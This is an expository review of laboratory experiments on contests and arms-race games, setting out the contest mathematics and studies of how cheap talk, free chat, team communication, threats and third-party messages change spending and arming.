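# Communication, monitoring and binding agreements in experimental races and arms-race games

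## How race games work and why players waste money in them

A race game is any game in which players spend effort or take risks to get ahead of each other. Economists use such games to model arms races, patent races, lobbying and lawsuits. In the laboratory, the players are usually students, they play for real money, and the prize does not grow when they compete harder for it. Whatever they spend on beating each other therefore comes out of their joint earnings, and both would do better if both held back. Experimenters have spent some decades studying what lets rivals stop racing.

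### The contest in numbers

Much of this work uses one simple race game, the contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock set out in 1980. Two players compete for a prize worth V. One spends x and the other spends y, neither knowing the other's choice. A lottery then picks the winner, and the first player's chance is x/(x + y), so a player who spends twice as much as the rival wins two times in three. Nobody gets any spending back. The first player's expected payoff, meaning the average over many plays, is

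V · x/(x + y) − x

Each extra unit of spending improves the odds, but by less than the unit before it. A little more spending adds V · y/(x + y)² to expected winnings per unit, and it stops being worthwhile where that figure falls to 1. Solving for x gives the best reply to a rival who spends y:

x = √(Vy) − y

Now let the prize be 100. If the rival spends 25, the best reply is √2500 − 25, which is also 25. Two players who each spend 25 are at a Nash equilibrium: neither can gain by changing course alone. Each wins half the time and has paid 25, so each expects 25. Half the prize has gone on waste, that is, on spending that only shifts who wins and creates nothing. (Real research races are not quite like this, since research spending can benefit outsiders.)

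Suppose the two agree to spend 5 each. Their chances are still even, and each now expects to earn 45. But if one player spends 5, the other does best by spending about 17.4. A player who breaks the agreement this way wins about 78% of the time and expects to earn about 60.3, while the partner who kept to it expects only 17.4. The cheater gains about 15.3, and the partner loses almost twice that.

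The size of the temptation depends on how ambitious the pact is:

| Each agrees to spend | Payoff if both comply | Best way to cheat | Cheater's payoff | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | a token sum | almost 100 | almost 50 |
| 5 | 45 | 17.4 | 60.3 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 21.6 | 46.8 | 6.8 |
| 15 | 35 | 23.7 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 25 (no pact) | 25 | none | 25 | 0 |

Deep cuts in spending benefit players the most but are also the hardest to maintain. Total disarmament is the extreme case, because a player whose rival spends nothing can win the prize for certain with a single coin.

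How much players could save also depends on how many of them there are and how decisive a small lead is. With four players, each spends 18.75 in equilibrium, wasting 75 of the 100. Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* describes a general version of the contest in which players' spending is raised to a power m to calculate their odds. At m = 0 the winner is drawn at random, so spending is pointless. The example here has m = 1. At m = 2, two players would each spend 50 in equilibrium and expect no net gain. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an auction in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins.

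### Two kinds of arming decision

Whether a pact can survive on trust depends on which of two classic games the rivals are playing. Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and arming. In a stag hunt, each country's best reply is to match the other's choice. Agranov explains in *Communication in Games* that the name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag is the better plan but also the riskier one. A country in this position wants to hold back and arms only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries do better if both hold back than if both arm, but arming is each country's best reply whatever the other does, so a country would arm even if it were certain of its rival's restraint.

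The difference is easy to see in the running example if each player can choose only 5 (restraint) or 25 (arming). The middle column of the table below is calculated from the contest formula. The last column is an invented stag hunt that differs from the middle column in one number.

| A player's own choice and the rival's | Payoff in the contest | Payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint against restraint | 45 | 45 |
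| Arming against restraint | 58.3 | 35 |
| Arming against arming | 25 | 25 |
| Restraint against arming | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The contest is a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more by arming than by holding back, whether the rival holds back (58.3 versus 45) or arms (25 versus 11.7), so arming is the better choice however likely the rival is to hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back is the better choice once a player thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same, so a credible reassurance might be all a player needs.

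When players can spend any amount in the allowed range, the contest is close to, but not exactly, a prisoner's dilemma, because no single amount is best against every amount the rival might spend. Pacts still have the same problem, because whenever the rival spends less than 25, the best reply is to spend more than the rival.

So a pact in the contest needs help from the rules of the game, and experimenters have several kinds of help to offer. The weakest is cheap talk: messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. A promise to spend 5 leaves every number in the tables as it was. At the other end is a binding agreement, which the rules themselves carry out, so that no party can break it. If the computer enters 5 for both players, the option of spending 17.4 is simply gone. (A non-binding agreement is one that any party is free to break.)

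Monitoring is what a player can see of the rival's effort, arsenal or past choices. In a game played once, discovering afterwards that the rival cheated comes too late to matter. It matters when the same two players may meet again. Experimenters control this with the continuation probability, the chance that a repeated game goes on for another round. At 90%, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and a player who gains an extra 15.3 by cheating today risks losing many later rounds of earning 45. A high enough chance of another round can keep players to the pact, as can a sufficiently large and certain fine.

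### How an experiment isolates one feature

Outside the laboratory, these features occur together. Two governments that trust each other enough to talk may also inspect each other's bases and expect to deal with each other for decades. If they avoid an arms race, nobody can tell which of these prevented it. As Abbink points out, no two wars differ in only one variable. An experimenter can isolate one variable by having different groups of people play versions of the same game, called treatments, that differ in a single feature. Agranov assesses the effect of communication by comparing games that have a message stage with otherwise identical games that don't.

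An experiment published in 2011 by the economist Roman Sheremeta shows a strength and a weakness of testing for confusion by changing one rule. Four players competed for a prize of 120, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Each player had a budget of 60 in one treatment and 40 in the other. Both budgets are well above 22.5, so the difference should not affect players who calculate correctly. But average spending was 29.3 with the larger budget and 21.0 with the smaller. Players choosing at random would average 30 and 20, so the result looks like evidence of confusion. However, Sheremeta acknowledges in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) that a larger budget also makes players richer, and richer players may care less about the cost, so the experiment may not isolate the effect of confusion.

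How players are paired also needs care, because some experiments keep the same opponents together for many rounds and others reshuffle them each round. Fixed opponents can learn to compete less hard against each other, so a study that added a chat window and also stopped reshuffling could not attribute any change in behavior to the chat. Even a well-controlled experiment is artificial. Abbink sees this as a trade-off for control and as a reason to use laboratory and field evidence together.

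### Why players spend more than the equilibrium

Real players usually earn less than 25 each because they spend more than the equilibrium amount. Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory contest in 1989, with pairs of players competing for $8. Equilibrium spending was $2 each, and average spending was significantly higher. Sheremeta later collected 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess over the equilibrium was 72%, and among the 28 it ranged from 10% to 256%. In the running example, a 72% excess would mean that each player spends 43 and has an expected gain of 7 instead of 25. In some of the studies, players lost money on average.

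That median overstates the problem for two rivals. Sheremeta's regression across the studies implies an excess of only about 22% when two players hold budgets equal to the prize and opponents change each round. The excess is much larger in bigger groups. Lim and colleagues, whose experiment Sheremeta describes, found an excess of 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. For a prize of 100, total spending would be about 65, 121 and 293, respectively.

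Wrong guesses about a rival's spending do not explain why players overspend, because the best reply never rises above 25. It is 21.6 against a rival who spends 10 and 22.6 against a rival who spends 43, so guessing too low or too high should make a player spend less. Overconfidence does not explain much either, at least for pairs. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that when two players overrate the effect of their own effort, both spend less, though with more than two players overconfidence can increase spending.

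Plain mistakes explain the overspending better. The budget experiment supports this, as do the two studies out of 30 that found no significant overspending, since both capped spending well below the value of the prize. How overspending varies with the budget is less settled. Chowdhury and Moffatt's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment with the same title as Sheremeta's review, reexamines the same data because Sheremeta assumed a straight line, while other work suggests a curve, or even a rise and then a fall. Mistakes are also hard to learn from in these contests, because players find out only whether they won, which is mostly luck, and overspending lowers their earnings only slightly. Spending 43 against a rival's 25 reduces the overspender's expected earnings by about 5 and the rival's by about 13.

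Making the game clearer reduces the waste, as we would expect if confusion is part of the cause. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, compared a typical laboratory contest with a raffle in which players buy tickets. Raffle players started with significantly lower bids and moved faster towards the bids that would earn them the most against the other players' bids. Sheremeta reviews other experiments that replaced the lottery with a rule that splits the prize in proportion to spending, which also brought spending closer to the equilibrium.

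Spending typically falls over the rounds of an experiment but stays above the equilibrium to the end, which suggests that some players want something besides the money. Sheremeta tested this by asking people to bid for a prize of zero. More than 40% of them bid, and those who did also tended to spend more when the prize was real. This result is only suggestive, because some may have bid because the experimenter seemed to expect it, and a player who is confused about a prize of 120 may be just as confused about a prize of zero. If winning has a private value on top of the prize, equilibrium spending rises in proportion to the total value of winning. To produce the median excess by itself, the pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72 on a prize of 100, which seems like a lot. Players may also care about finishing ahead of the others, and Mago and colleagues classed 67% of their subjects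 as status-seekers of this kind. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, adds impulsivity as possibly one of the most important factors, measured with a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Several of these causes probably operate at once, and nobody has cleanly separated them.

Players do not overspend in every race game. Abbink describes a 1998 experiment by Durham and colleagues in which players divided their resources between producing and fighting over what both had produced. Arming was doubly wasteful because it also shrank the prize. Players put somewhat less into fighting than the equilibrium predicted, but far more than they would have if they had cooperated. A later experiment by Carter and Anderton, with one attacker and one defender, also found no systematic overspending. In both games, spending secured a share of the output rather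 than a chance of winning all of it, which may partly explain why players did not overspend.

Contest theory predicts the direction of changes in spending better than the level of spending. Sheremeta reports that total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of contestants, and falls when the players are unequal or luck matters more, as the theory predicts. A comparison between two treatments can therefore be informative even when spending in both is well above the equilibrium. However, the effect of a chat window or a contract should be measured against what players spend without it, not against the theoretical 25. If two players would otherwise spend 43 each, keeping a pact to spend 5 saves each player 38, rather than the 20 that theory implies.

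## When talk between rivals prevents an arms build-up

A chat window is the simplest thing to add to a race game, but in theory it could have no effect. A player who plans to arm can promise peace as easily as one who doesn't, so the rival may ignore every message. Senders then have no reason to make their messages informative, which in turn gives the rival no reason to listen. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one.

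### When a message is worth believing

People seldom send meaningless messages. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. They propose two tests for a message about the speaker's own plans. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Between two friends who want to eat together, "I'm off to the Italian place" passes both tests.

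A promise of restraint in a prisoner's dilemma is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. It is not self-committing because the player who makes it would rather break it. In the contest used as the running example, a player whose rival agrees to spend 5 would rather spend 17.4. The promise is not self-signalling because every player wants the rival to spend little, whatever that player plans to spend.

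In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a stag hunt in which two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 8. A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag wants to hunt it too, so a promise to do so is self-committing. But a hunter who has secretly decided to hunt hares also wants the other to hunt the stag, because he then earns 8 instead of 7. Honest and dishonest hunters would therefore make the same promise, and Aumann concluded that neither hunter learns anything from an agreement to hunt the stag. The same argument applies to arms control, since every government would like its rival to disarm, including a government that is about to arm.

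Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic of Aumann's objection but suspected that talk would work anyway. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the objection is compelling if players choose before they speak, but much less clear if they speak before they choose.

### Two tests of Aumann's objection

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found that messages increased cooperation mainly when senders had yet to make their own choice. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds of a stag hunt with changing partners, and one player in each pair could mark a slip of paper to show which option they intended to choose. Both players hunted the stag in 16% of pairs without slips and in 86% when the sender filled in the slip before choosing. When senders had to choose first, the figure was 38%, and results varied widely between groups: two of the six cooperated almost all the time and two almost never.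 The difference between 38% and 16% was not statistically significant in Charness's most cautious test.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997; journal version 2001) got a very different result in Manchester in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* Both players announced their intentions at the same time, by computer. The experiment used two games, and in both, hunting the stag together paid each player 1,000. In one, an ordinary stag hunt, hunting hares paid 800 whatever the other player did, so a hare hunter had no reason to mislead the other player. In the second, which followed Aumann's pattern, hunting hares paid 900 if the other player hunted the stag and 700 otherwise. Without messages, players mostly hunted hares in both games.

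| | Ordinary stag hunt | Aumann's version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who both announced the stag | 148 | 130 |
| Pairs who then both hunted it | 137 | 32 |
| Both hunted the stag, share of all pairs with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| The same share without messages | 2% | 5.5% |

Players made similar announcements in the two games. What differed was whether they acted on them, which is what Aumann's argument predicts.

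Charness then ran the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona, with one sender per pair and paper slips, and both players chose stag in 84% of pairs. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain the failure in Manchester. Having two senders in Manchester may have made the messages harder to interpret, although Cooper and colleagues had found in 1992 that two senders did better than one in the ordinary stag hunt. Agranov reviewed the later experiments and finds that one-way messages work reliably, while the results of two-way messages vary more from study to study. Charness suggests that messages on paper may be more convincing than messages on a screen, or that students in the two cities expected different things of their partners.

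With the Manchester payoffs, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 87.5% likely to do the same. In Barcelona, senders who promised to hunt the stag kept their word 89% of the time, just enough to make believing them worthwhile. In Manchester, players kept the same promise 45% of the time, so the most profitable plan was to promise to hunt the stag and then hunt hares. In both places, players who acted on their experience would have carried on as before. A population can apparently fall into either habit, and a modest loss of trust may be enough to move it from hunting stags to hunting hares.

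Honest messages do not guarantee cooperation either. Clark and colleagues tested another stag hunt in which every player wanted the rival to match their choice, so no one could gain by lying. Players kept most of their agreements, but they announced stag only about half the time, and most pairs hunted hares.

### A chain of fear, and how messages could break it

In these experiments, everyone knew what the other player stood to gain. A government often can't tell whether its rival is merely nervous or would arm regardless. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, built a model of this uncertainty. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A player who builds pays a cost c, which only that player knows, and gains a small amount μ if the rival stays unarmed. A player who stays unarmed while the rival builds loses a larger amount d.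 If the rival builds with probability p, building is worthwhile when

c ≤ (1 − p) · μ + p · d

Suppose, for illustration, that μ is 0.1, d is 20 and players' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. One player in a hundred has a cost below 0.1 and will build whatever the rival does. Everyone else would prefer that neither side built. But a 1% chance of meeting an armed rival raises the right-hand side of the formula to about 0.3, so the 3% of players with costs below 0.3 build. When the chance is 3%, players with costs up to 0.7 build out of fear. The share who build rises from 1% to 3%, 7%, 15%, 31% and 62%, and at the next step everyone builds.

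Baliga and Sjöström prove that universal arming is the only equilibrium whenever F(c) · d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players whose cost is c or less. They call this the multiplier condition. It fails if there are too few nervous players. If nobody in the example had a cost between 0.1 and 0.3, the few players who always build would frighten nobody else into building, so only 1% of players would build.

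Messages can create a gap of this kind. Suppose each player says "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing whether to build. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the players with the lowest costs ("very tough") and the highest ("normal") both say Dove, while those in between ("fairly tough") say Hawk. If both players say Hawk, neither builds, but if only one does, both build. If both say Dove, very tough players build and normal players don't.

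Fairly tough players admit that they are aggressive because they care most about matching the rival's choice. Saying Hawk gets them into more arms races, but they always know what the rival will do next. Very tough players pose as Doves, hoping to catch a rival unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström interpret Hitler's 1935 naval accord with Britain this way. Normal players know that some Doves are lying, but they can still trust a Dove because the fairly tough players have identified themselves and the remaining threat is small.

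With the invented numbers, solving the model's conditions gives a population of about 81% normal players, 11% fairly tough and 7% very tough. Both players build in about 21% of pairs, compared with every pair when nobody can talk. In another 12%, a very tough player builds while a trusting rival does not. Neither builds in the remaining two thirds. The risk of an arms race falls towards zero as the share of players who always build does.

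The result shows that talk can help but doesn't guarantee that it will, because there is also a "babbling" equilibrium in which players ignore each other's messages and everyone builds. It also depends on most players being willing to hold back if the other side does. Baliga and Sjöström say that talking beforehand doesn't help when both sides are known to prefer arming whatever the other does.

### The Birmingham arms-race experiment

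Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a simplified version of this model with 160 students at the University of Birmingham. Each played once, against an anonymous partner. Each player had a 10% chance of being "aggressive", with a building cost of 3 points; a 40% chance of being "fairly aggressive", with a cost of 5.1; and a 50% chance of being "normal", with a cost of 8 or 9, depending on the treatment. A player who built alone gained 5 points, and a player who alone did not build lost 11. Each point was worth 50p, and Khan added 14 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose money. Players knew these chances and their own type, but not their partner's. They saw the options only as X and Y, with no mention of weapons. In half of the treatments, partners could write whatever they liked to each other for a limited time before choosing.

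| Cost of building for a normal player | Chose "Build" without talk | Chose "Build" with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 points (fear-spiral treatment) | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Chat almost eliminated building, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Khan's introduction reverses the effect at one point, but the results tables clearly show less building with chat. The fear spiral had no such visible effect. Khan expected more building when normal players had a cost of 8, but a gap of 22 to 26 could easily be chance.

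Khan suggests that the students may not have followed the long chain of reasoning about what others believe. The payoffs offer a simpler explanation. Building is worthwhile when its cost is at most 5 + 6p, where p is the chance that the partner builds. Fairly aggressive players, whose cost is 5.1, should build if there is at least a 2% chance that their partner will, and 10% of partners are aggressive. So half of all players should build. For a normal player, the break-even cost is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 11 = 8. A normal player in the fear-spiral treatment who reasoned perfectly this far would have been indifferent between building and holding back. One with a cost of 9 would have lost only one point by building. Everyone building is also an equilibrium in both treatments. The experiment was therefore a weak test of the fear spiral, and the small gap is hardly evidence against it.

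The chat result doesn't confirm the Hawk-and-Dove story either. If the fairly aggressive 40% had said Hawk and everyone else Dove, 48% of pairs would have contained one of each, and both partners in those pairs would have built. Only 3 players in 40 built. The students seem simply to have agreed not to build and believed each other.

Most players had reason to hold back if they believed their partner would too. Even a fairly aggressive player with a peaceful partner earned 14 points by holding back and 13.9 by building. Only aggressive players gained from breaking an agreement, and they gained just 2 points, or £1. About four in every 40 players were expected to be this aggressive, so the three who built may have been among them. Each treatment had only 20 pairs, so the exact rate of building with chat is uncertain.

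### When breaking a promise pays

In Khan's game, nine players in ten wanted to match a peaceful partner. If players care only about money, none would want to do so in the running contest or in a prisoner's dilemma. Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same paper slips that had worked so well in the stag hunt. In 71 of 90 pairs the sender promised to cooperate, but only 7 of those 71 senders cooperated. Both players cooperated in only 2 pairs. Charness ran no version without slips, so the promises may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't help much.

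Free conversation does better. Agranov reports a fairly strong consensus that communication increases cooperation in social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Agranov also describes Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of experiments on prisoner's dilemmas, public goods and shared resources, which found that communication helps more in larger groups. Nobody has yet explained this result, which is surprising because in a larger group agreement should be harder to reach and cheating easier to hide.

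Talk between rivals has also reduced spending in contests. *Communication and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf, 2015) cites several studies with this result, including Harbring (2006). Eisenkopf and Bächtiger (2013) found that talk combined with third-party punishment prevented almost all overuse of a shared resource. In his 2015 experiment, Eisenkopf examined what might undermine talk once a conflict is under way.

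In that experiment, 109 pairs of students in Konstanz played the running contest with every number multiplied by ten, so the prize was 1,000 points a round and each player would spend 250 in equilibrium. Partners stayed together for 50 rounds. Some pairs could chat for a minute before each of rounds 11 to 25, but not after that. In half of the treatments, a single prize of 50,000 points, worth €25, replaced the 50 separate prizes. It went to the winner of one round drawn at random at the end.

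| Average spending | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–25 | Rounds 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize every round, no chat | 275 | 227 | 198 |
| Prize every round, chat in rounds 11–25 | 260 | 32 | 29 |
| One large prize, no chat | 226 | 223 | 239 |
| One large prize, chat in rounds 11–25 | 240 | 51 | 63 |

Most pairs agreed in their first minute of chat to spend almost nothing. If both players were spending 1 point, one who switched to 31 would gain about 440 points in that round, a large gain compared with the prize. Many pairs still kept to their agreement for 25 rounds after they could no longer talk.

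The single large prize made agreements less durable. Eisenkopf counted a conflict as settled if average spending over the last five rounds was no more than 1 point. By this measure, 70% of conflicts were settled when there was a prize every round, compared with 42% when there was one large prize. These figures exclude pairs who had made peace before the chat began and include treatments in which a third party joined the conversation (which made no measurable difference). With many prizes, two players who both spend almost nothing earn similar amounts, and some pairs even took turns winning. With a single prize, the same restraint gives both players an equal chance of winning, but the winner still earns €25 more.

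Pairs that had fought hard before the chat were also less likely to make peace, though the effect was small. For every extra 100 points a pair had spent before the chat, it spent about 16 more during the chat and 15 more afterwards. Resentment may explain this, or some people may be more combative and spend more in every phase. Eisenkopf did not randomly assign how hard pairs fought before the chat, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

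### Free chat, fixed messages and why talk works

In a stag hunt, where a player mainly needs reassurance that the other will cooperate, choosing a fixed message about what one intends to do is often enough. In social dilemmas, Agranov finds that such messages have little or no effect, while free written chat helps and talking face to face helps most. Some of this evidence comes from comparing different experiments, but Palfrey and colleagues tested both fixed messages and free chat in one setting, a project that went ahead only if enough group members contributed. Free chat made groups more efficient, but fixed messages about members' intentions or costs did not.

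The wording of a promise may matter less than who composed it. Charness and Dufwenberg studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then repay the trust or exploit it. Messages that the second player wrote freely made the first somewhat more willing to trust. A ready-made message promising to do the right thing had no such effect, so the word "promise" alone evidently does not persuade people. But free messages can also include reasons, jokes and friendliness, any of which could explain their effect.

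Chat may have produced these results by helping players understand the game. A player who hasn't noticed that both would gain by holding back can hear it from the other. The Konstanz experiment partly tested this by letting players without a chat partner use the chat period to write about their own behavior. Their spending fell slightly or not at all. Time to reflect was therefore not enough, though a partner may point out something that a player would never have noticed alone.

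Shared expectations explain more, at least in stag hunts. Khan asked players to predict their partner's choice, and those who expected the partner to build were significantly more likely to build themselves. In a contest, expectations alone can't explain restraint, because a player who cares only about money and is sure that the rival will spend 1 should spend 31. Restraint makes sense only if the player also wants to cooperate with someone who is cooperating. Farrell and Rabin note that many people seem to have this preference. For such people, a prisoner's dilemma with modest stakes is effectively a stag hunt, and reassurance works for the same reason it does in a stag hunt.

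People may also dislike breaking their word. The 64 senders in Barcelona who promised to cooperate and then defected show that this dislike can be weak when the promise is a tick on a slip of paper and the partner will change in the next round. The Konstanz players made agreements in their own words with a partner they would keep meeting, and those agreements lasted much better. Fear of retaliation probably contributed, since a cheated partner could fight back in the next round. But the chance to retaliate seldom produced peace by itself, as only two of the 27 pairs who played all 50 rounds without chat ended in a settlement. Fear of retaliation also cannot explain restraint in the last round, when none could follow. Most of the settled pairs spent so little over the last five rounds that a final betrayal is unlikely, although one would have earned a player only about 22 euro cents.

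## When talk makes competition worse

The Konstanz rivals who made peace could talk freely with each other, including about how much each would spend. Other experiments changed who could talk or what they could say. Teammates discussed how to beat another team, defenders threatened challengers, an outsider told two rivals what to do, or strangers sent each other friendly remarks. The rivals could not negotiate mutual restraint in any of these experiments, and the effects of communication ranged from halving aggression to nearly doubling spending.

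### Talk inside competing teams

Members of a team competing for a prize need to agree on how hard to fight, and each may prefer to leave the effort to the others. This can limit the conflict between teams. *Effects of Intra-Group Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* (Bornstein, 1999) found that, in a repeated contest between groups, people who could not talk to their own group gradually learned that contributing to its effort was not worthwhile.

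Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, studied this problem in a weakest-link contest. Two teams of three competed for 30 rounds, and each member of the winning team received 60 experimental francs, worth about 3 cents each. Members chose their spending privately and paid whatever they chose, but the team's strength in the lottery was the lowest amount any member spent. A member who spent 12 francs while a teammate spent 5 therefore wasted 7.

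Poor coordination within teams can save both teams money. Nobody gains by spending more than their teammates, so a team whose members each spend 5 can get stuck there. Without talk, any level from 0 to 15 can be part of an equilibrium if all teammates spend the same amount. A team that can talk can raise its spending together, and then it acts like a single player in the running contest. When both teams can talk, the only equilibrium is for every member to spend 15, a quarter of the prize.

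Some teams could chat privately for a minute before each round. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015) added contests in which only one team could chat. Each of the three versions had eight pairs of teams.

| Who could chat with teammates | Spending per member | Expected earnings per member |
|---|---|---|
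| Neither team | 11.2 | 18.8 |
| Both teams | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| One team: the team with chat | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| One team: the team without chat | 11.3 | 12.0 |

Chat helped teammates coordinate, reducing the average amount that members spent above their least generous teammate from 2.9 francs to 1.3. But this saving of 1.6 francs was small compared with the 9-franc rise in players' total spending. Teams that could chat spent more than the 15 francs that theory predicts for a perfectly united team.

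The transcripts suggest why. Players used most chats to reach an agreement within their team. In 17% to 38% of chats, depending on the treatment, someone urged the team to compete harder. Players spent more after such messages, though this may be partly because keen competitors are more likely to send them.

Letting opposing teams talk to each other in the 2012 experiment had the opposite effect, making competition less destructive and raising earnings. *Communication in intergroup conflicts* (Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori, 2012) made the same comparison in a contest where a team's strength was the sum of its members' spending. Talk only within groups again raised spending compared with no talk, while open talk led the groups to take turns winning. The harm from private team talk therefore doesn't depend on the weakest-link rule.

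Whether talk within teams does harm depends on what the effort produces. Sutter and Strassmair (2007), in *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*, also found that such talk raised effort, but in their tournament the extra effort increased the players' earnings. Talk that helps a sales team sell more makes matters worse when the teams are only competing for a fixed prize.

Talk can also change who wins. In *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, Zhang (2016) had teams of three compete against teams of five for 18 tokens, which the winners shared. Each player had one token to contribute or keep, and the team that contributed more won. The larger team won about half the time without chat, because its members had more trouble coordinating, and about 88% of the time with chat. Zhang also ran a version in which each team had to make one unanimous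 decision. Contributions were about the same as with chat, so talking had evidently made each team behave like a single player.

### Teams that chose to talk

Cason and colleagues also tested whether teams would choose private chat, given that it costs both teams money. Another 24 teams played ten rounds without chat, then voted on whether to open their own chat window for the next ten. Of the 72 players, 65 voted in favor, but the vote had to be unanimous within a team, so 17 teams could talk. After those ten rounds, the players voted again, and 68 were in favor. Only one of the 17 teams gave up its chat. Spending and earnings were much the same as when the experimenters had imposed the chat.

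Cason and colleagues compare this choice to a prisoner's dilemma. In their theory, having chat never makes a team worse off, whether or not the other team has it, yet both teams do better if neither has it. The measured earnings fit this theory only partly. Opening a chat window raised a team's earnings from 18.8 to 22.7 when the other team was silent, but lowered them from 12.0 to 9.9 when the other team could talk. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the data don't clearly show that a team gains by talking. The drop from 18.8 when neither team talks to 9.9 when both do is much more certain.

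Financial self-interest alone is therefore a weak explanation for such lopsided votes. Cason and colleagues suggest that people may simply like talking to their teammates, or may care about the group and about winning. Fear of falling behind may also have mattered, since a team could close its own channel but not its opponent's. The four teams that opened a chat window only at the second vote had all earned less than their opponents in the previous ten rounds.

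### Threats

Unlike messages in a private team chat, threats are addressed to the rival, but they announce a plan to fight instead of offering to hold back. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, tested costless threats in an entry-deterrence game, in which a defender faced eight challengers one after another. Each challenger decided whether to challenge, and a challenged defender either fought or gave way. A third of defenders were "strong" and earned more by fighting. The rest were "weak" and earned more from any single challenge by giving way, but they could fight early challengers to look strong to later ones, who saw how the defender had responded before.

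Players first went through this sequence five times without messages. After that, defenders could tell each challenger in advance whether they would fight. Later challengers did not see the message, so an empty threat did not hurt a defender's credibility with them. Weak and strong defenders had the same reason to threaten, so theory predicts that challengers will ignore the threats.

The threats deterred many challengers at first. Without messages, 83% of first challengers went ahead, compared with 38% of those who received a threat. The same 16 defenders were also 16% more likely to fight the first challenger after threatening to do so, although the evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.06). Because challenges fell by more than half, there were still fewer fights overall in the first encounter.

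The deterrent effect largely disappeared after the second challenger. Threats then did more harm when a defender had already given way once and so was almost certainly weak. Fewer than 3% of these defenders were prepared to fight when they couldn't send messages, compared with 17% when they could. The threats hardly deterred challengers, 85% of whom went ahead after a threat, compared with 95% when there were no messages. Multiplying these rates suggests that fights broke out in about 14% of such encounters with messages and less than 3% without them.

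Tingley and Walter suggest two explanations. An early threat may show that the defender understands the game, and people may like to act consistently with what they have said. The second explanation fits the defenders who fought after they had lost their reputation. However, all players played the version with messages last, so practice may explain some of the changes.

An earlier experiment combined talk with the ability to do harm. Around 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss asked pairs of players to run trucking companies whose shortest routes shared a one-lane road. Delays cost money, so the players did best by taking turns. In some pairs, one or both players controlled a gate that could block the other's truck. Pairs without gates made a profit, pairs with one gate lost money and pairs with two gates lost the most. Giving players an intercom didn't solve the problem,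 since they seldom used it. Requiring them to talk improved results if only one player had a gate, but not if both did.

### Messages from third parties

An outsider can also speak to both rivals at once. Khan describes a 2012 model in which Baliga and Sjöström added a third party to their arms-race game. The third party knows how costly arming is for one player, A, and makes a public statement before A and B choose. A provocateur wants A to arm and B to hold back. In equilibrium, it sends a hawkish message only when A is a borderline case who will arm if B does. B learns from the message that A is not committed to peace and becomes more likely to arm, which leads A to arm as well. A peacemaker would call for peace whatever A's cost was, so B learns nothing from the call, and in theory it has no effect.

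Students in Mexico City played a game based on this model in 2015. A player who held back earned 95 points if the partner did too, but only 10 if the partner was aggressive. An aggressive player earned 105 points against a peaceful partner and 95 against an aggressive one, minus a private cost that was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95. Most players therefore wanted to match their partner's choice. In the first half of the experiment, 101 students played without a third party, while 46 played with a peacemaker and 53 with a provocateur. The third parties were also students, and they earned points according to what the other two players did.

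| Third party | Messages urging aggression | Players who chose aggression |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.4% |
| Peacemaker | 8.9% | 18.5% |
| Provocateur | 49.5% | 33.8% |

The peacemaker halved aggression and the provocateur made no significant difference, roughly the reverse of what the theory predicts. Messages from both types of third party revealed nothing about the first player's cost, but players followed them anyway, becoming more aggressive after a hawkish message and more peaceful after a dovish one. A call for peace worked about equally well whether it came from a peacemaker or a provocateur. Provocateurs had little overall effect because about half of their messages called for peace.

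The most likely explanation is that a public suggestion helps two players who want to match each other's choices settle on the same one. This influence may weaken with experience. Students who had already played 13 rounds without a third party still followed provocateurs, but they did not respond differently to a peacemaker's hawkish and dovish messages. But that comparison is weak, because only about 7% of the peacemakers' messages were hawkish by then.

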